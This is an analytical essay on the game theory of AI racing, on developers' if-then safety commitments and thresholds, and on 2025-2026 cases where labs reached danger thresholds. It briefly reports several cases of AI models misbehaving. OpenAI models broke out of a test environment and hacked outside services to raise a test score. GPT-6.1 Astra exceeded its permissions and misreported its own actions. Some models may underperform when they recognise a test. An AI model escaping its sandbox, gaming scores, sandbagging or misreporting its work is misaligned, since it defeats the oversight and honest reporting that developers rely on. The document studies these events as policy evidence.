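Their formulas give the following ranges for two evenly matched states. They interpret the last variable, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

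| W | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

With the values in the first row, a moratorium can serve both states' interests if the gap in value between a safe loss and a disaster is at least 1.6 times the gap between a safe win and a safe loss. This condition is easy to meet if disaster means extinction.

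News about the danger could be bad enough to restrain two equal rivals but not a state that has fallen behind. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by twice the boost that sprinting gives. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does. Sprinting raises the laggard's chance of winning from about 5 to 18 percent, so it sprints unless C is above 3.9.

Certainty about feasibility strongly favours racing in this model. The first two rows show that doubling σ halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable. But σ is mathematically the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so this is really another sign that luck restrains racers in close races.

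Roussel and colleagues argue that the harm states expect from a disaster is what matters, and that it is rising. Their evidence includes the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since. These are good signs that concern has grown, but they don't show that C has risen, because C measures perceived harm relative to the perceived value of winning, which may have grown as fast.

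### The argument that a shared disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it works. The first to deploy pays a cost I and takes most of the value, leaving a share S for the follower. The system works with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are

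leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state prefers leading to following when the first is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever V is more than

I/((1 − 2S)π).

This value doesn't depend on D, so Tan concludes that states will rush to deploy however terrible a disaster would be. But the value of V at which deployment is worthwhile in itself, counting the expected disaster, rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region. In it, states deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if AGI had never been deployed.

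Suppose I is 1, S is 0 and the system has an 80 percent chance of working:

| Loss to each state, D | V at which leading beats following | V at which deploying is worthwhile for the leader | V at which it is worthwhile for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

The cancellation applies fully to how bad a disaster would be but only partly to how likely it is. If the chance that the system works falls from 80 to 50 percent, the value in the second column rises from 1.25 to 2. States wait for a somewhat larger prize because they are less likely to collect it. They would do this even if failure harmed nobody.

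Tan is pessimistic about warning shots, limited AI disasters that might frighten the world into cooperating. Such an accident would raise everyone's estimate of D, but D has no effect on the decision to deploy. The accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, because a penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out as D does. In the example with D = 10, a deposit of 20 would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still have some effect. The other way is to share the prize, and giving the follower 40 percent of the value would also be enough.

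### What happens if one side waits

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first keeps the peace and gets a payoff of zero, so the prize needed to justify striking rises with the damage a war would do. The formula for that prize is the same as the formula for the prize that justifies deploying AGI when S is 0. The contrast therefore comes entirely from Tan's assumption that waiting prevents disaster in the nuclear case but has no effect on the danger in the AGI case, because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment.

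Neither case has to be true of AI. Suppose that both states can wait for now at no cost, and take D = 10 and V = 3, which is inside the suicide region. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first pays the cost of deployment. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −2 |
| **State deploys** | −0.6 | −1.3 |

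This is a coordination game. A state should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, as Tan argues, but it should wait if it expects its rival to wait. This holds throughout the suicide region, so a larger D, which widens that region, also widens the range of prizes for which joint waiting is stable. News of a larger D can therefore deter deployment after all, provided each state has some reason to think its own restraint will keep the other from deploying.

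The same cancellation occurs in Abraham and colleagues' model. Once one country accelerates, both bear the cost c whatever the other does, so c drops out of the other's decision. The two papers agree that c doesn't affect the decision of a state whose rival is certain to accelerate, but they disagree about whether states are in that position. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region concerns a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default.

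That seems too quick, since companies in the middle of a race can still slow down. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the preferences of people in a coordination game, but they are also easy to profess when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

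Pausing can reduce the danger even when the rival keeps racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, it wins safely. For two equal states in the first row of their table, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its pause lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 percent. This is why a high enough C produces Safe Harmony, in which a state pauses whatever its rival does. If pausing meant certain defeat, Safe Harmony would disappear for equal states, and only Trust and Preemption would remain.

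Fudenberg and Koh make a more realistic version of the same assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that model safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk at any moment depends on how far the most advanced firm has run ahead of it. A leader that slows down reduces the risk for everyone until its rival catches up. In one of their examples, a firm with a slight lead has gone exactly as far as is safe. Relative to its initial rate of profit, their formulas give these payoffs:

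| What the leader does | What the follower does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Catches up, then slows down too | 0.370 |
| Keeps racing | Keeps racing | 0.345 |
| Slows down until the follower catches up, then races | Keeps racing | 0.340 |

The leader gains from slowing down if the follower will slow down in return, and loses only a little if it won't. If the effective risk were about 11 percent higher, the leader would gain from a brief slowdown even against a follower that never stopped racing. If the risk were a little over half as high, or lower, firms that started out tied could not sustain a permanent joint slowdown. More danger therefore leads to more restraint, the opposite of Tan's result.

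In this model, a follower that slows down alone does not reduce the risk, because the leader determines it. Tan's reasoning is more convincing for a follower that expects the leader to go ahead than for the leader.

The answer changes again if each developer that crosses the threshold adds a separate risk of disaster. Suppose that in the hold-or-cross example each crossing has its own probability q of causing disaster. At e = 0.5, a rival that sees the other cross now does best to hold if q is more than one third. At full enmity it would still follow, because it considers losing as bad as disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in its author's comments: if a loser's misaligned system can also cause disaster, a high enough probability of disaster makes pausing the best choice even for a side acting alone.

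So the dispute is largely a factual one, about whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. It probably does when the main danger comes from the most advanced system and the leader waits, or when many separate systems could each cause a disaster. Restraint lowers the risk much less if someone else will release an equally dangerous system within weeks.

The AI race experiment doesn't settle this question, because each setback affected only one player and no disaster could affect everyone. People may also respond less to stated risks than the theory predicts. To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When simulated players strongly favoured what paid best, the most successful strategy at a 60 percent risk was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At a 90 percent risk, it was to start with Safe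 and then copy. The simulation matched the real players' choices better when its players behaved much more randomly.

### When rivals read the same evidence differently

In all the examples so far, rivals agree about the danger. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both leave cases where rivals disagree to later work.

In the hold-or-cross example, one optimist is enough to start a race. Suppose e is 1 and both rivals have read the same study. A concludes that q is 0.3 and B concludes that it is 0.9. A crosses, because it would do so even if B held. If B knows what A believes, it crosses too. B thinks disaster is almost certain once A crosses, but by its own estimate it gets 0.05 by following and nothing by holding.

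If their errors balance, so that the true figure is 0.6, they run a 60 percent risk. If they had pooled their estimates and settled on 0.6, both could have held back. Sharing evidence can therefore prevent a risk that neither would have taken with a better estimate. It doesn't always help, since rivals whose estimates were 0.3 and 0.6 would average 0.45 and cross anyway.

The more racers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger badly enough to cross the threshold. If each has an independent one in five chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent with two racers, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. This is a form of what Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse.

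Racers who agree on how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about who would cause it. Tan considers a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. It therefore sees following as riskier than leading, so D no longer cancels out when it compares the two. This gives the state an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success.

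Suppose again that I is 1 and S is 0, and that the state gives its own system an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's a 70 percent chance. With D = 0, the state would lead once V reached 1.25. With D = 5 it would lead once V reached about 0.63, and with D = 10 it would lead however small the prize. If both states believe their own system is more likely to work, at least one is wrong, and learning that disaster would be worse makes both hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who have each presented their company's work as a safeguard against less careful or less trustworthy rivals.

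By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system was safer would become less willing to lead as D rose, although few companies seem to think this of their competitors. Even a state that thinks its own system is safer would prefer that nobody deployed yet. With D = 10 and V = 3, deploying gives it −0.6, compared with zero if both wait. An alarming result speeds it up only if it expects the rival to go ahead, so credible evidence that the rival will wait would do more to restrain it than another estimate of the danger.

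A racer that is sure there is no danger behaves much like the rival that never stops in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each firm thinks it might face such a rival. If the firms have little trust that the other is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are in fact willing. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

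Announcing one's fears is a poor way to build that trust. At full enmity, each rival in the hold-or-cross example is better off if the other holds, whatever q is and whatever it plans to do itself. So even a racer that intends to cross has a reason to tell the others that crossing would be very dangerous.

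## Do if-then commitments turn thresholds into stopping points?

A developer that makes an if-then commitment states in advance what evidence would make it act and what it would then do. That makes the commitment harder to fake than a stated fear of disaster, which any racer can express whatever it plans to do. If all the leading developers made such commitments and kept them, each would have a reason to expect the others to stop at a danger threshold.

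### The original case

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023 and made the case for them in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Rivals can disagree about when danger will come and still agree on what to do if it does. Suppose a six-month halt would cost a company $10 billion. An executive who sees a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold in the next three years expects the promise to cost $0.5 billion. A colleague who puts the chance at 80 percent expects it to cost $8 billion but also to prevent a disaster, so both can sign. The weakness is that the promise seems least expensive to people who don't expect to have to halt, and they discover its real cost only when the threshold is close.

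Karnofsky also expected practical benefits. Evaluators would know what to test for, and security teams would know what they had to build and by when. Governments could later turn commitments that had worked into regulation. If companies could sell powerful models only with strong safeguards, they might compete to improve those safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's early policy rated risks from low to critical and promised to release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's early policy let it continue even if its safeguards were not ready, because it promised either to put deployment or development on hold or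 to add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests.

By December 2025, METR had found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, according to Anterola and colleagues. Eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development.

### Where the chain can break

A threshold stops a developer only if the developer defines it, tests for it, judges the results, applies safeguards or halts, and lets others verify all this. If each of these five steps worked 90 percent of the time and failures were independent, one developer would complete all five 59 percent of the time, and two rivals would both do so 35 percent of the time.

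The first difficulty is that a threshold's wording can be ambiguous. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds covered "significant help" to expert-backed teams developing weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such help on a very literal reading, but said this reading missed the risks it had in mind. It revised the threshold the next month.

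Tests are noisy even when a threshold is clearly worded. Anterola and colleagues rely on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent will fail all ten attempts 35 percent of the time, and so look harmless. Scores also depend on how much computing power testers allow. Some models improved by up to 59 percent with ten times as much computing power, and showed no sign of levelling off.

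Testers can also miss a capability through haste. Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. A model may also recognise a test and underperform. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one reason Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in the biological weapons trials.

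When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, people have to decide by judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's risk report from that month and found it inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of tests METR had run itself.

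By August the result was extremely close to the threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

Nobody can measure research progress to within 0.03. METR's later estimate of the speed-up was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. With evidence this uncertain, the answer depends largely on who has to prove what. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, and their company has a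 lot to gain from going ahead. But such judgements can also lean towards caution. Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 without proof that either model had crossed a threshold.

The safeguards may not work. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who steals the model can retrain it to stop refusing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. A company can therefore believe it is keeping its commitment when it isn't.

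Rivals also need to know whether a developer is keeping its promise, and competition makes this hard to show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its contents, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give embedded outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

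### Thresholds that move

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the company's changes. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and adapt on its own would trigger more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It also dropped a planned sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold, because evaluators could not reliably predict how large a buffer they needed.

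In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to stop. That month it also released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as having crossed the lower threshold for biological weapons.

The most revealing change is to the AI research threshold. In April 2026, the threshold required progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. Since July, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would now slow to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. This meets the April condition but not the July one, which requires 20.

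Anthropic's reason is sensible. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't suggest that. But a few weeks after raising the threshold, it privately estimated that it was just short of the old factor of 2. The change didn't let it avoid the threshold for long, because in November it declared the revised threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner notes that only the day before, Anthropic had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

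*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, takes a harsher view of moving thresholds. It lists promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system seemed to deceive its developers or feign good intentions. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so the post argues that companies should pause now. But people in 2020 could have been wrong about which abilities were dangerous. Anthropic gave much the same reason for changing its self-copying threshold.

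A revision is more convincing if the company makes it while its models are still far from the threshold, and if its revisions sometimes add restrictions. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025, but it made several of its relaxations when its models were close to the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model has technically crossed it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has crossed no threshold. If he is right, rivals learn less from a company's written threshold than from its general attitude to risk.

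### What three companies promise

Anthropic still listed its July 2026 policy as current on 2 December. The table compares that policy with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that Anterola and colleagues used.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress doubles, or models could replace all research staff at no more than about five times the cost | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | AI has sped up progress substantially compared with the past |
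| Biological weapons (lower threshold) | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Hacking | No threshold | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important software flaws | Help with major attacks that adds severe expected harm |
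| Other developers | Some promises to delay depend on what competitors do | Its risk assessment takes account of what others do | Its framework protects society only if others provide similar protection |

Only the AI research thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI contain numbers. The lower biological thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but they use the words "significant", "meaningful" and "severe", so each company decides when a model has reached its threshold.

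OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking, while Anthropic's has none. OpenAI added safeguards in April 2026 after classifying GPT-5.5 as "High". Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its undefined hacking category in February. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but its competitors couldn't have predicted that from the policy.

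The companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI withholds a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, while Google DeepMind ties its AI research threshold to a level of security. Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all important development work and regular tests of how its models behave. Its recommendations for the industry go further, and include protection against model theft even by well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that no user, insider or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, and crossing the threshold does not by itself require a halt.

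### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policies required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February version removed that commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

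This argument depends on whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk, a question on which the models of shared disaster differ. Anthropic gave up the promise because it thought a competitor might make it too burdensome to keep, and it conceded that this had not yet happened.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and he also raises the question of why anyone else should commit if Anthropic can't. This matters because the outcome of a coordination game depends on what the players expect each other to do. When one company withdraws a promise, its competitors have reason to expect that other promises may be withdrawn too once they become hard to keep. But if competitors already expected Anthropic to abandon its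 promise, the promise was doing little to restrain them, and they may find a narrower one easier to believe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises that depend on its competitors. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
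- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside these promises, but doesn't commit to it. The promise to delay while ahead also means little when companies are only weeks apart.

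Game theory supports conditions like these. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this reference, if a developer is careful no matter what, its rival gets 7 by rushing and 5 by being careful, and the developer gets 0 if the rival rushes. If the developer will be careful only as long as its rival is, the rival can expect 1 from rushing and 5 from being careful, so it does better to be careful. The condition protects the developer from falling behind and gives the rival a reason for restraint. In the coordination game, an unconditional promise is enough, because a rival that is sure the developer will keep it gets 5 by being careful and 3 by rushing.

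This reasoning assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose two developers will both stay careful unless they see the other relax, and each has a 5 percent chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed. If either makes this mistake, it relaxes and the other follows, just as it would after a real defection. After two years, there is a 56 percent chance that careful behaviour has broken down through such a mistake, although neither developer wanted this. With five developers and the same chance of error for each, it is 87 percent.

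Anthropic's promise about careful competitors avoids that problem, but it doesn't apply until there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there are three, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show this, the promise applies only 51 percent of the time. Two developers with the same rule could also each wait for the other to go first.

Judging a model by how much risk it adds to what others already cause can weaken safeguards even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose two companies' models could each help someone build a biological weapon, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent whether one or both are available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model wouldn't reduce the risk, even though withdrawing both would eliminate it. Anthropic has some protection against this because it promises to say when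 its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

### A common floor

Shared thresholds would make it harder for a company to relax its commitments because a competitor has. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds for the whole industry, with shared tests that outsiders could check. Companies could act before reaching a threshold, but would have to act once they reached it.

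For hacking and biological weapons, they begin with the expected harm that AI adds, given a model's test scores and who can use it. For hacking, they start from about $500 billion of worldwide damage a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central estimates for a model as capable as Mythos Preview are:

| Who can use the model | Extra damage per year |
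|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $68 billion |
| Approved customers | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure that comes with public access to bring the extra damage below $1 billion, a benchmark taken from a California law. These estimates are rough because they leave out AI's help to defenders and most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They also can't show where the threshold should be, because the same method gives about $50 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack.

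The proposed hacking threshold therefore rests on the simpler fact that no model completed the whole attack before 2026. A company would have to add safeguards once a model's success rate was distinguishable from zero, using a number of attempts set in advance and a fixed amount of computing power. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25 percent.

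The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5 percent success rate has a 40 percent chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. If companies instead had to show that the lower end of the estimated success rate was above 5 percent, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 attempts. Mythos Preview would have crossed that threshold in April, but GPT-5.5 would not have.

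The AI research threshold is crossed when progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Using Anthropic's version of the index, Anterola and colleagues found that Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year. That pace is well below the five-times threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, which also depends on why progress sped up.

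A company could avoid this threshold by delaying a release. If it gained 25 points in 100 days, its rate would be 5.6 times the trend. If it waited another 20 days, the rate would fall to 4.6 times the trend, and its staff could keep using the model to build the next one. Anterola and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that outside audits might be needed. They also admit that the measure is backward-looking, since a new model can speed up research only after its developer has built it.

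They don't propose a number for biological weapons. No existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack. There have also been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check an estimate against.

A minimum that every company can accept will tend to follow the least demanding existing policy. The five-times threshold follows that pattern, whereas Anthropic declared its own threshold met when METR's estimate of the speed-up was only about two times. Companies might treat the common minimum as permission to continue until they reach it. No existing body enforces a shared minimum. California's law penalises a developer only for breaking its own policy, which may discourage companies from making specific promises.

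### Precise lines and vague ones

A precise threshold gives rivals a shared stopping point, which helped groups in the climate experiments, and makes it obvious when someone has passed it. If the threshold is vague, each company can decide that its own model is still on the safe side, and its competitors can't tell whether it is being honest.

But a company that knows exactly where the line is can work right up to it, which leaves no margin for errors in its tests. It can also manipulate the measurement, for example by delaying a release to lower its measured rate of progress. A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a LessWrong post that recommends if-then commitments as part of a treaty, asks whether the plan is to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there.

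The one advantage of vagueness is that it leaves room for caution when a test misses something. OpenAI and Anthropic could add safeguards to models that might have been dangerous without first proving that they were. A strict numerical rule would not have required those safeguards.

Companies could get some of both advantages by using precise thresholds as early warnings. A modest score on a shared test would trigger safeguards and an outside review well before anyone thinks a halt is necessary. The reviewers would then judge the harder question. Anthropic says that adding earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible for AI research, but it hasn't set any. The proposed common threshold for hacking can no longer serve as an early warning, because two companies' models crossed it in April 2026, three months before the proposal appeared.

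## What have developers done when a threshold was reached?

Since 2025, developers have publicly announced several times that one of their models had reached a danger threshold, or might have. These announcements offer some evidence of whether such news restrains rivals or makes them hurry.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. It added filters that blocked a narrow range of questions about such weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, so that stealing the model would take longer.

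Eight weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that this model could help a novice, but treated it as "High" in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. That month, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for such weapons.

Restraint seems to have spread quickly here, and Amodei describes one way this can happen. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

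But OpenAI had already said in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" in biology, and it would have struggled to build the safeguards from scratch in eight weeks. The leading developers also train similar models by similar methods, so they would tend to reach the same threshold at about the same time even if none copied the others' precautions.

The case is also weak evidence that crossing a threshold spurs rivals. Few paying customers want help with biological weapons, so a company that blocks such help loses little business, and its competitors gain little by offering it. All of these companies still released their models.

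### Hacking in 2026

Hacking skill is worth more, because a model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find its weak points. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, to help secure their software. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold by then, so it did not require this restriction. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

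OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking in the same month and added safeguards. GPT-5.5 came too soon to be a reaction to Mythos Preview, since developers take months to train a model. But it limited the benefit of Anthropic's restraint. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that offering a model like Mythos Preview only to approved customers, rather than to the public, avoids about $68 billion of damage a year, or $11 billion over two months. Much of that benefit disappears if the public can use a rival's model that is nearly as capable. In June, Anthropic itself launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

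The next case involved a formal threshold, the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. It sits above "High", and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical level for hacking.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The models were trying to get a higher score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

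OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then extended its monitoring beyond training and tests to everything Astra did with tools.

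These dates indicate that the incident led to the first stoppage and the threshold led to the extra monitoring. OpenAI gives both as reasons for slowing down, so it isn't clear whether the threshold alone would have led to the two-week pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

None of this delayed the release for long. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after concluding that the model might have reached the Critical level.

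### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. But the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions properly.

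These evaluations measured how the model tends to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do. A model can have a dangerous tendency without crossing any new capability threshold, and a company that tested only capabilities would have had no reason to shelve this one. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that it will give up a planned release over a safety test, but weak evidence about if-then commitments based on capability.

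OpenAI also lost fairly little by giving up this release. GPT-6 Astra was weeks old, and OpenAI had launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same decision. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

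Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects to a private company making that decision. OpenAI apparently acted unilaterally, with no promise from any competitor in return. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later, too soon for the decision to have influenced that model much.

### Anthropic's research threshold

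Thresholds for automated AI research are harder for developers to honor than those for weapons or hacking, because developers need the dangerous capability to win the race.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Submits a confidential draft of its share filing | |
| 7 August | | Concludes that Astra may have critical hacking ability |
| By 11 September | | Launches GPT-6 Astra, and Altman raises a joint pause with staff |
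| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 28 September | | News breaks that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | Files publicly for its share sale | |
| 10 November | Declares its AI research threshold met | |
| 19 November | Shares begin trading | |
| 30 November | Announces a training delay | Proposes shared limits on capability |

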